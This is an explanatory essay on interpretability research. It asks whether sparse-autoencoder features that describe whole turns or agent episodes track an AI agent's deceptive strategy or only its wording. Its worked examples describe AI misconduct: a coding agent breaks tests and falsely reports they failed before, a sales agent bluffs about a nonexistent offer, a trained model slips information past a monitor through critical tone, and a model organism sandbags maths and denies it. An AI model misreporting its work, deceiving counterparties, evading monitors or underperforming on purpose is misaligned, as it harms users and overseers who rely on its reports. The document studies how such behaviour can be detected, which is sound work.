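# Testing whether sequence-level interpretability features track an agent's strategy or only its wording

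## Features that describe a whole span or episode

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behavior. One of its main tools for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks the model's internal state at each word into a short list of "features". Many features match something people can name, such as legal language, Python code or an apology. Ordinary SAE features describe single words or pieces of words, but since late 2025 several research groups have trained versions that describe a whole sentence, chat turn or passage with one set of features.

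Features that describe a whole span or episode would be useful for overseeing AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by writing messages, calling software tools and reading the results. An episode is one full run of an agent, with all its messages, calls and results. Much of what an overseer wants to know about an episode concerns the agent's strategy, meaning a way of acting towards an outcome that would change in predictable ways if the agent's goal, beliefs or incentives changed. Suppose a feature labelled "conceals its plan" fires on a turn. The label doesn't show whether the feature responds to the plan or to surface cues, which are words, topics, formats or lengths that tend to accompany such plans. If it responds to surface cues, it will miss a concealed plan in unfamiliar wording and fire on honest messages that sound furtive.

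### Activations, dictionaries and labels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, this vector has 3,584 entries. A token's activation depends on the earlier tokens as well as the token itself, so the same word gets different activations in different contexts. Single entries seldom mean anything by themselves. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the model represents far more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in the space of activations, one for each concept.

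An SAE tries to undo the overlap. In the standard form, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, an encoder turns the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer vector $\mathbf{f}$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

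The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

where the first term is the error of the rebuilt activation and the second is a charge for using features, with $\lambda$ setting the price. The outcome is a dictionary with many entries, of which only a few are active at a time. Each entry is a feature. Its value $f_i$ measures how strongly it is present, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it contributes. The dictionaries that He and colleagues trained on Qwen3-1.7B have about 16,000 or 65,000 entries, with a target of 80 or 160 active ones per token. Some other designs drop the penalty and simply keep the largest values. One of them, BatchTopK, comes up repeatedly below.

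Neither term of the SAE's loss measures meaning, behaviour or purpose. A direction enters the dictionary because it helps to reconstruct activations with few active features. A probe differs from an SAE feature because it is a classifier that researchers train on labelled activations, so they specify what it should detect from the start.

Training produces tens of thousands of unnamed features, so researchers have a language model describe them. For *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson gave Claude the 25 texts that activated a feature most strongly and had it write a short description. Other groups also score the descriptions. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write an explanation of each feature, then use it to sort texts that activate the feature from texts that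 do not. They compared three kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, and all three scored 0.83, although they differ a good deal in what their features respond to. The researchers also warn that both the writing and the scoring are very noisy.

A more basic limit than noise is that such a score measures only whether the label predicts the feature's firing on one particular mix of texts. If every activating text conceals a plan and also contains the word "quietly", and the other texts do neither, then "conceals a plan" and "contains the word quietly" get the same score. The labelling model's instructions can influence which label it chooses. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prompted their model for a general pattern of "topic, domain, style, intent, or discourse function" and told it not to look for trigger tokens. This makes sense for passage-level features, but it also means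 that a feature driven by a few words will tend to get an abstract-sounding name. A label such as "conceals its plan" is a hypothesis that a language model formed by reading text, without access to what the writer was trying to do.

### Pooling token features

The simplest way to get one value per feature for a long text is to run an ordinary token-level SAE and combine its values across tokens. Here $f_{t,i}$ is the value of feature $i$ at token $t$ in a span of $T$ tokens. Four rules for combining these values are common, and they can disagree about which of two turns contains more of a feature. For example, a feature might fire once at strength 6 in a short turn of 100 tokens, and on 100 tokens at strength 0.2 in a long turn of 1,000 tokens.

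| Rule | Value for the span | Short turn | Long turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_t f_{t,i}$ | 6 | 20 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t f_{t,i}$ | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Maximum | $\max_t f_{t,i}$ | 6 | 0.2 |
| Fired at least once | 1 if any $f_{t,i} > 0$ | 1 | 1 |

The long turn scores higher under the sum, the short turn scores higher under the mean and the maximum, and the two tie under the binary rule. Each rule also makes the score depend on surface properties of the text in its own way. Sums grow with length, so if deceptive turns run longer than honest ones, a feature that fires a little on everything will look like a deception feature. The binary rule has a milder form of the same problem, since a longer text offers more chances to fire. Under the maximum, a single word can determine the value for the whole turn. The mean corrects for length but nearly erases the signal from a one-sentence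 lie in a long and otherwise truthful report.

People who use pooled features mostly pick the rule that does best on their task. *SAE-FiRE* (2025) sums features over earnings-call transcripts of up to 20,000 tokens to predict earnings surprises. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports that sums did slightly but consistently better than maxima on document search, probably because repeated weak activations are also evidence, which the maximum discards. For detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic language, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, chose their own binary rule, which sums each feature's values and records a 1 if the total exceeds 1. Classifiers trained on these binary values did about as well as the best variant that kept only each token's strongest features, and they beat word counts. In all of these tasks,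 the answer depends mostly on the content of the text. Good results on them therefore show that a pooling rule preserves content, but don't give a reason to prefer that rule for detecting strategy.

### Training on the average of a turn

Pooling after the fact leaves the features themselves as they were, and many token-level features detect single words or bits of syntax. Der and colleagues therefore moved the averaging in front of the SAE. For a turn $T$ with $|T|$ tokens they compute

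$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

and train the SAE to rebuild $\bar{x}$, with the loss $\|\bar{x} - \text{dec}(\text{enc}(\bar{x}))\|^2$. The architecture and the code stay the same, because the average of many vectors has the same shape as one of them. For their main comparisons they took activations from layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, about 70% of the way through the model, on the assistant's turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The dictionary has 32,768 features, about 128 of them active per turn. One pass over the data means 1.58 million averages where a token-level SAE would see 266 million tokens.

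The SAE has to be retrained on averaged activations because they differ from the single-token activations it first learned from. The token-level SAE reconstructed the averages with a normalised error of 0.355, compared with 0.162 on single tokens and 0.097 for the SAE trained on averages. A nested version learns both kinds of feature in one dictionary, using half of it for averages and all of it for single tokens.

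Der and colleagues use an idea from signal processing to explain why averages should produce higher-level features. They treat the activations along a turn as a signal. Much of each activation encodes the token's position and the likely next token, which change from one position to the next, while the subject and manner of the text change slowly. Averaging acts as a low-pass filter that smooths out the fast changes and keeps the slow ones.

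A little algebra shows what the filter can and cannot do. Split each activation into a part $c$ that every token of the turn shares and a part $e_t$ that varies:

$$x_t = c + e_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar{x} = c + \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t} e_t$$

If the varying parts point in unrelated directions, their average shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{|T|}$, so over 400 tokens it is about a twentieth the size of a single token's varying part. The shared part, $c$, does not shrink. It contains everything that stays constant over the turn, which may well include the agent's strategy, but also includes the topic, the language, the style, the persona the model has taken on, and the format, such as a bulleted list or a block of JSON.

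The central difficulty with features at this scale is that averaging removes surface cues tied to particular positions but leaves other surface cues mixed in with the strategy. Averaging can't separate the two, and the training loss does little to help. When a strategy and a format nearly always occur together in the training data, one feature for both gives a lower loss than two separate features. Repeated wording also remains in the average, as when an agent writes "to be fully transparent" in every paragraph. Wang and colleagues note that their own averages keep surface details along with meaning.

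Nothing guarantees that $c$ captures the strategy. If the deceptive part of a 400-token turn is one 20-token sentence, that sentence gets 5% of the weight. Der and colleagues mention earlier findings that models store a summary of a sentence at its full stop, and facts about a name at the name's last token. An equal average dilutes information stored at single tokens.

In one of their examples, a held-out turn reads: "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95." This is wrong, and the turn-averaged SAE has an active feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". No token-level feature on that turn has a label about error. The turn-level feature seems to track a property of behaviour, but a feature that simply recognised digit-exclusion puzzles would get the same label. The two activating examples they print for it are also wrong answers to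 puzzles of the same form, and chatbots of that period often got such puzzles wrong. Checking whether the feature also activates on correct answers to these puzzles would distinguish the two explanations.

Over longer spans, most of the active features seem to describe subject matter. The same SAE, trained on chat turns, also encoded documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens as single spans, roughly the length of a modest agent episode. The features for a 26,920-token financial document are accurate, but nearly all of them are topics, such as investment advice, macroeconomics, index funds and earnings reports. A computer graphics paper activated a feature for video game tips and lore, as one would expect from a neighbouring subject.

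Persona features are more relevant here than topic features because a persona is closer to a strategy. Der and colleagues prompted the model to flatter its users, prompted it to be honest and direct, and ranked the features by the ratio of their mean activations in the two sets of replies. This method, called contrastive selection, is how most people look for a strategy feature. Among the turn-averaged features, "Friendly farewell and closing pleasantries from assistant" ranked first, with a ratio of 76, while compliments and flattery ranked sixth. For hallucination, where the prompt told the model to invent facts with confidence, the top feature was labeled "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events", which is close to the opposite. The lists also contain many apt features, and the researchers attribute some of the noise to stylistic shifts that their prompts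 caused by accident. Those shifts are a problem for anyone looking for a strategy, because a friendly sign-off separates the flattering replies from the honest ones very well but is not sycophancy.

### Smoothness, steps and neighbours

Several designs change what the dictionary is trained to reconstruct or predict, which changes the mix of information its features hold. The temporal SAE of Bhalla and colleagues still processes one token at a time, but it reserves a fifth of its features as high-level ones and adds a contrastive term to the loss. This term pushes the high-level features to take similar values on adjacent tokens and dissimilar values on tokens from other texts. The design is based on a model of language in which some variables, including the speaker's intent, change slowly while syntax changes quickly. In the tests, however, the label for "semantic" content was the subject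 category of an exam question, such as high school European history. The loss favours features that hold steady within a text and differ between texts, and topic fits that description at least as well as intent does.

The same researchers encountered a surface cue when they applied their features to a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. Features for violence and crime separated the rejected replies from the chosen ones, as expected, but so did features for formal language, quotations and transition phrases. The cause was length. Raters had often preferred a short, useless reply to a longer harmful one, and the longer replies contained more of everything. The features were useful for exposing this, but someone who picked a "harmfulness" feature from the same ranking without looking further could easily have chosen one that fires on transition phrases.

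For reasoning models, the natural span is the step, a sentence or line in the chain of thought the model writes before it answers. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) summarise each step by the activation at the line break that ends it, rather than by an average, and train an SAE on those activations. Some of the resulting directions correspond to behaviours such as reflection and backtracking (giving up one approach for another), and others cluster by response length. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes an SAE trained on complete responses, with one embedding for each answer from reinforcement-learning episodes.

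The step-level SAE in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) departs furthest from the standard design. Its encoder is a whole transformer that reads the preceding context $C_k$ and then the step $s_k$. A linear layer turns the final hidden state into a sparse vector. The decoder, also a transformer, reconstructs the text of the step from the context and the sparse vector. The loss adds the cross-entropy of the reconstructed text to a sparsity penalty, whose weight adjusts during training to keep sparsity near a target. Since the decoder also receives the context, the sparse vector needs to hold only what the step adds. To check this, the researchers took vectors from one context and decoded them in another. Judge models rated the results between 4.91 and 4.99 out of 5 for independence from the original context.

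In principle, this design addresses the problem of the shared part $c$, because a topic that runs through the whole chain is already in the context and the vector can omit it. But the vector can omit a persistent strategy for the same reason. If an agent settles on a deceptive plan in step 1 and follows it through step 9, the plan may already be in the context by step 9, so that step's features need not represent it. The design is therefore better suited to detecting a change of strategy than its continuation.

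The step features largely capture surface properties of the text. Yang and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take the sparse features as input. On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, the version built from Qwen2.5-0.5B predicted a step's length with an error of 2.10 tokens, compared with 28.04 for always guessing the average. Perplexity on the step's first token, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is, fell from 61.01 to 4.09. Whether a step was correct was predicted with 78.58% accuracy, compared with 70.49% for always guessing the more common answer. This pattern follows from the training objective, since the decoder needs a step's first word and length to write it out. The features are also limited as evidence about a particular agent. The encoder and decoder start from small models and then train on text, so when the researchers use them to score a larger model's reasoning,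 the features describe that model's text as another network reads it and don't use the larger model's own activations.

Wang and colleagues compared the choices most systematically. They cut ordinary documents into adjacent chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, ran each chunk through Qwen3.5-9B-Base separately so that neither could influence the other, and averaged the activations of each. Call the averages of two neighbouring chunks $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, and write $\hat{y}(\cdot)$ for the SAE's output. Leaving out a scaling constant and an auxiliary term that revives unused features, the first two designs have these losses:

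$$\text{Mean-Chunk: } \|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A\|^2 \qquad \text{Cross-Chunk: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|^2 + \|\hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A\|^2\right)$$

Mean-Chunk is close to the turn-averaged SAE applied to arbitrary passages. Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbouring chunk from a given chunk. Joint-Chunk does both with one dictionary of 65,536 features. All the features reconstruct the chunk itself, and the first half also predict its neighbour. In the main setting, reconstruction has a weight of 0.8 and prediction 0.2.

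Prediction across chunks is a clever way to get rid of wording, because a phrase that occurs only in chunk A is of little use for guessing chunk B. It worked, too. In a search for the other half of a document among 749 candidates of equal length, where query and target shared almost no vocabulary, Cross-Chunk placed the right one in the top five 77.0% of the time. The best token-level SAE managed 64.1%. But two halves of one document share a subject, an author, a register and a layout, and each of these helps the prediction. The researchers themselves expect shared topics to do much of the work. In an agent episode, neighbouring stretches would also share the task, the tools and the format of the tool output. A constant strategy would help as well, in competition with all of that. (Mean-Chunk, the plainer design, came out ahead on steering and on finding backtracking in passages without the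 usual cue words.)

### What the published scores measure

The strongest results for turn-level features come from two kinds of test that Der and colleagues ran on 2,000 held-out turns, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. In the first, discrimination, the judge sees the labels of the features active on a turn and has to pick the matching text from ten candidates, nine of them random. Guessing would give 10%. Turn-averaged features reached 73.9%, and token-level features pooled by maximum reached 95.0%. The token-level features scored higher because a rare word identifies a text better than a summary does.

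The second test measures coverage, or how completely the feature labels describe a turn. Claude first wrote a structured summary of each turn with 24 fields, from domain and tone to certainty and text type. The judge then saw the summary and two lists of feature labels, and chose the list that described the text more completely. It chose the turn-averaged features in 87.9% of comparisons on average, and in 79.7% of those against the maximum-pooled token features. The turn-averaged features also came first on two other measures of coverage, a five-way ranking and a similarity score between embeddings of the labels and the summary fields.

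The coverage result depends heavily on the judge. In a separate check, the researchers wrote the start of the judge's answer, a common way to get structured output, and Sonnet's preference for turn-averaged features dropped to 49.1%, about chance. The figure for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was 82.7% with this method and 62.7% without it. Three of the four set-ups favour turn-averaged features, so their coverage is probably better, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

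Neither test shows whether features track the model's strategy, however good the judge is. Two of the 24 fields, "intent" and "rhetorical strategy", sound relevant, but Claude filled them in from the text alone. In the printed example, a short paragraph about apples and oranges, the intent is to inform the reader of the differences between two everyday items, and the rhetorical strategy is a point-by-point comparison. If the model had written the same text for a different reason, the summary, the ten candidates and the correct choice would all stay the same. A feature list that missed the difference would therefore score just as well on both tests. Der and colleagues expect turn-averaged features to do better at judging whether a response shows a safety-relevant trait. They may be right, but these scores do not test that prediction.

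Wang and colleagues tested for surface cues more directly. They drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and gave a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ten texts that strongly activated each feature, all from different held-out documents, without identifying the SAE it came from. A feature counted as high-level if one coherent semantic or functional concept explained at least six of the ten texts and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, a named entity, markup or punctuation, was enough on its own. By this standard, 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features were high-level, compared with 17.2% of those from the token-level BatchTopK dictionary trained on the same data.

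Twice the share is a real gain, and the random draw makes it more convincing than a gallery of chosen examples. But the share measures something broader than strategy. The rubric excludes "generic topical consistency", but a specific subject such as volcanic eruptions is a coherent semantic concept, so a feature for it should pass, as should one for recipes or angry customer reviews. The judge also saw only texts on which the feature fired strongly. Such a sample can suggest what the texts have in common, but it can't show whether the feature stays silent when only the concept is removed, or fires when the concept appears in an unfamiliar setting.

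### One message from two plans

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move its billing system to a new software library, and the agent ends the episode with this message: "The migration is complete. Two tests still fail, but both failed before I started, so I left them alone." In one episode, the agent ran the tests before starting, saw two fail, and reported that. In another, it saw all the tests pass at the start, then broke two and wrote the same message because it expected the user to accept the work without checking.

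The two messages have the same topic, tone, format and length, so a language model that sees only the message could not write a summary or label that distinguishes them. The activations can still differ because they depend on everything the agent has read so far, including the early test results, so a feature could in principle separate the two episodes. To find out whether a given feature does, experimenters need to change the cue words but keep the strategy, change the strategy but keep the wording, steer the agent along the feature's direction, and score the feature on held-out episodes whose true strategy they know.

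## Stating the strategy claim so that it can fail

Before running these experiments, researchers have to turn the feature's label into predictions that could turn out wrong. The label "deceives its partner" doesn't specify whether a true but misleading statement counts, or whether the feature should be active when the agent decides to deceive or when it speaks. Unless these points are settled first, almost any result fits the label. If the feature fires on an honest message, for example, someone can always suggest that the agent considered lying.

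Suppose a company's agent is selling a used delivery van over chat and tells the buyer, "We have another offer at $14,000, so I can't go lower," when there is no other offer. A turn-level feature fires strongly on this message and others like it, and a labelling model has named the feature "deceives its partner".

### Four claims about one feature

That label could stand for any of four claims, which become harder to establish from the top of the table to the bottom.

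| Claim | Prediction for the van negotiation | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The feature is higher on bluffs than on honest turns, in episodes like those behind the label | No gap on fresh episodes of the same kind |
| Wording | It stays high on bluffs in unfamiliar words and low on honest turns that contain the usual words | Silence on reworded bluffs, or firing on honest turns with the cue words |
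| Goal or belief | It changes with what the seller knows or wants, even when the message stays the same | The same value whether or not the other offer exists |
| Use | Strengthening or removing it changes how often the seller bluffs, by more than comparable edits do | An equal effect from edits along unrelated directions |

An automatic label supports only the correlation claim. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence into three levels from causal theory: associations in observed data, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. They place automatic descriptions of SAE features at the lowest level, association. Such evidence cannot distinguish a feature that tracks bluffing from one that tracks talk of rival buyers unless the test set includes sellers who really have another offer.

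The wording claim is stronger, but it is still about text. A feature for "mentions a competing buyer" would activate even after a good deal of rewording. Only the goal claim requires the feature to activate differently for two sellers who send the same message when one has an offer in its inbox and the other does not.

The use claim concerns what the feature does, which can be quite different from what it responds to. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that describes SAE features both by the texts that activate them and by the effect of intervening on them. Among features with reliable descriptions of both kinds, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%. So amplifying a feature that fires on bluffs might only make the seller talk about prices.

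Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a finer scale of six levels. At the lowest level, some decoder can read the feature from the activations. The fifth level is steering, and the highest is an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. They warn that the levels do not form a chain of logical implications, and neither do the four claims here. A model could use a feature that tracks only wording, or carry an accurate trace of its own plan that has no effect on anything. Their scale also assumes that someone has already named the property, whereas the wording and goal claims are about which property the feature carries.

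A negative result doesn't count equally against all four. If the feature is regularly high on honest sellers, that shows conclusively that it does not track deception. A failed intervention is less conclusive. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested whether a model's later explanation of its answer draws on its internal record of a cue. The cue was a sentence added to multiple-choice questions in which an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and it raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. In the most promising case, a direction recovered the cue with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and editing along it had a larger effect than editing along a random direction of matched geometry. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the record is "not established", because the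 model might use the information at another site or in another form.

### Reflexes, fiction and changed beliefs

To test the goal claim, experimenters need episodes in which they know what the agent was trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

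They adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, by its shape. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by instinct, and a dog that whines at the door without needing to go out may only have learned that whining leads to the garden. A poker player's bluff is different because it depends on what the player expects the opponent to believe. If the dog whines just the same when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit. The equivalent test for the van is to tell the seller that the buyer can see the seller's inbox. The seller should drop or change the bluff if it is part of a plan, and carry on if it is a reflex.

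Outcomes alone often can't show whether a model is following a strategy or a habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decides whether to approve them. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The trained model described disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got the information past the monitor. It might have planned this, or it might have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. The researchers expect it was a habit, because the training was so narrow. A feature that fires on these summaries could be labelled "evades the monitor" when it only tracks a critical tone.

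Role-play also makes dishonesty hard to identify, because a model that states a falsehood in character may not be trying to deceive anyone. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but opened with stage directions about snapping to attention. MASK would label the reply dishonest, although the model may only have been writing a character's dialogue, as a novelist does. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to meet such prompts in real use. All but Gemma 3 27B judged most of the MASK sets much less plausible than prompts from real applications, though the question itself may have biased them toward that answer. A popular insider-trading test has the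 same weakness, because it instructs the model to be a trading bot called Alpha, which then has to answer to its boss about an illegal trade.

Some apparent lies look more like awkward refusals than attempts to fool anyone. In an early version of the Harm Pressure dataset, since revised, the user says that a correct answer to a virology question will help build a bioweapon and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately disrupting the plan.

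A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the system prompt (the standing instructions that open a conversation) told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, the researchers found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. But after a MASK prompt, telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always restored its usual identity, and this also worked when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". The researchers conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen may have changed its belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was sincere.

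These problems distort scores in both directions. A feature that tracks real deception will score poorly if the "lies" in the test set include sincere statements and fiction, while one that only responds to an instruction to play a shady character will score very well. Contrastive selection makes such inflated scores likely whenever the two sets of replies come from opposite prompts.

### Ways around the labelling problem

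Smith and colleagues describe the difficulty behind all of these cases with a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions. Anyone who knows two of the three can make a fair guess at the third. An animal's desires are mostly known, so observers can infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's beliefs and desires are both in doubt, and in plain conversation the only action it can take is to say something. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) examines a model's internal representations and requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use before one counts as a belief. Accuracy or coherence alone is not enough, since many structures in a network will have one or the other.

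Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find them all useful but insufficient. One is to look for known falsehoods and ignore intent. This is easier, but a model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right, and it is unclear whether fiction counts as false. Another is to take labels from the chain of thought. A stated intent to deceive gives a reliable label, but all deception without such a statement is then labeled honest, so a detector of written scheming is mistaken for a detector of deception.

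Fine-tuning a known belief into a model is hard to verify. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, not necessarily what it believes, and researchers have to check whether the belief took hold with the same doubtful methods they would use on any model. Studying deception in agents that take real actions gives better evidence of belief. For example, a seller might say it has another offer and then go looking for buyers, which suggests it doesn't believe its own claim. But each episode also has more rival explanations. The last option is to train a detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises. It may well do so, but nobody can check without trustworthy examples of strategic deception. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, came to a similar view of the deception studies they reviewed, which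 leave open whether models were pursuing a goal or matching patterns in artificial prompts.

Fine-tuning has improved since Smith and colleagues wrote. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 model organisms, which are models given a known hidden goal or behaviour, and tested some of them on tasks where the hidden belief should affect the answer but isn't mentioned. One organism believes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it chose the feminine form. The gender organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B behaved as intended in 78% of such cases and those built on Qwen 3.5 27B in 60%, while an earlier "female" organism from another group assumed a male user 23% of the time. This is good evidence that the organisms learned more than a memorised denial. But Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity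 in the method, because showing that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. The test set can therefore never include lies that leave no trace in any setting.

### Statements the model believes false

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, take up the option of ignoring intent and define their target precisely. They work with trained probes, not SAE features, but the definition serves for either. Let $r$ be the model's final reply, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of statements it asserts, and $C$ everything that came before, including the model's own reasoning. The transcript contains a knowing falsehood for model $M$ if

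$$\text{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C) \quad \text{for at least one } s \in \mathcal{S},$$

that is, if the model believes in that context that something it asserts is false. A statement that happens to be true can therefore still qualify. For the purposes of the definition, a model believes a statement if any one of three criteria holds:

1. Contextual evidence: the context clearly supports the statement, as when the seller's inbox search returns no offers.
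2. Neutral elicitation: the context contains some pressure to deny the statement, and the model asserts it with high probability once the experimenters remove that pressure and change as little else as possible. In one test, the researchers kept exam questions that a model answered with the same letter in ten out of ten attempts, then added a hint that pointed to another letter.
3. Trained-in belief: the model does well on a training corpus that it could only fit by taking the statement to be true.

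Under the contextual criterion, the transcript alone decides the label, so one dataset can be used for many models. That let Hollinsworth and colleagues assemble 163,016 labelled transcripts, with an estimated 0.74% of labels wrong. The other two criteria cover cases that can't be labelled from the transcript alone. For example, two of their model organisms deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them is lying.

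Stating the claim this way leaves out much of what people mean by strategy. The coding agent from the billing migration knowingly says something false when it writes that two tests failed before it started. If it had written only "Two tests still fail", it would have hidden just as much without saying anything false. A seller that decides in round one to invent an offer in round five tells no lie in the first four rounds. Hollinsworth and colleagues recover some of these cases by adding a question after each of an agent's actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and filling in the answer "No". This turns a silent action into a false statement that their probes can score. If the claim is about a feature on ordinary turns, however, a score on an added question is evidence about different text.

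The definition also doesn't exclude fiction, since part of the dataset comes from MASK. The trained-in criterion has a weakness too. One organism from Cooney and colleagues deliberately underperforms on maths questions in English, and it reasoned about doing so on 94% of unfamiliar maths problems. Yet the probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues barely separated its false denials from honest ones. The probe's AUROC, the chance that a random lie scores above a random honest answer, was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. It rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when questioned without such an example, and they support this with a second method for reading activations. They may be right, but if researchers can blame the label whenever the detector fails, their claim can't be falsified,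 so they need to fix the criterion for belief before they see the scores.

### The acting model and the reader model

A strategy claim must also specify whose activations the feature comes from. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. They ran the transcripts through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and pooled the features of a ready-made SAE over the player's own output. One feature was labelled "Proposing pacts while secretly planning aggression against same powers". The transcripts include the player's private thinking and its orders, so the plan that the label calls secret was already in the text Gemma processed.

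The evidence for that feature is weak. Yan and colleagues tested whether a label helped a judge model tell early training games from late ones. The feature's label raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on a small sample, far from significant ($p = 0.653$), and a label about diplomatic framing words raised it by 35.0 ($p = 0.071$). Neither result is evidence about whether the feature tracks a planned betrayal, and Yan and colleagues say that causal relationships and model internals are largely untested.

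A reader model that sees text $T$ computes a feature value $g(T)$, which is the same for any two episodes with the same text. The acting model's value is $h_\theta(C)$, where $C$ is its full context and $\theta$ its weights. This value can differ between identical messages only if $C$ contains something that $T$ leaves out, as in the two billing episodes, or if training has given two agents different weights. The same weights on exactly the same context produce the same activations, so every experiment with matched wording has to change either the earlier context or the weights.

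A model can also be a reader of the text used to train its own SAE. Der and colleagues trained their turn-averaged SAE on conversations from other chatbots, so its feature for wrong answers to digit puzzles shows at most that Qwen can recognise such answers. Reader features are still useful for searching large sets of transcripts, and they can support the correlation and wording claims. They support the goal claim only as far as the text reveals the goal. They can't support the use claim, because editing the reader's activations doesn't affect the agent.

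### A template for the van negotiation

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. They propose that researchers state whether a claim is causal, how the evidence is meant to identify the cause, what this assumes, and how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails. They also propose stress-testing at least one assumption. The entries below apply this to the van, with invented feature values.

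| Entry | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Feature | One turn-level feature, from the seller's own activations while it writes the turn |
| Claim | Goal or belief: high when the seller asserts something its records contradict, low when the records support it. Not causal |
| Ground truth | Contextual evidence, from the inbox and vehicle record that the seller reads first |
| Scale | Average of 4.0 on bluffs and 0.5 on honest turns in fresh episodes; above 3 counts as high, below 1.5 as low |
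| Refuted if | The average is high on honest turns with the same message |
| Assumption to stress | The seller treats the sale as real and not as a story; repeat under a plain prompt with realistic records |

The entry for the feature should state which turns the claim covers. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that an agent's commitment to a plan may build up gradually over many steps and features, with no single step that represents it cleanly. Here the claim covers only the turn with the bluff, so it would not count against the claim if the feature were inactive in earlier rounds.

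The rival explanations come next. Suppose the bluffs behind the label nearly all contain the phrase "another offer", discuss rival buyers, list the terms in bullet points, follow a prompt to be a ruthless negotiator, run long, and come in the last round. Four kinds of test turn can separate these cues from the claim and from each other:

- A: the original turn, word for word, but with a real offer in the inbox.
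- B: a bluff about a rival buyer in new words, in one short sentence, in the first round, under the ruthless prompt.
- C: a short bluff about the van's mileage, in bullet points, in the last round, under a neutral prompt.
- D: a long, honest turn about delivery, in plain prose, in the last round, under the ruthless prompt.

| What drives the feature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, as claimed | Low | High | High | Low |
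| Word ("another offer") | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Topic (rival buyers) | High | High | Low | Low |
| Format (bullet points) | High | Low | High | Low |
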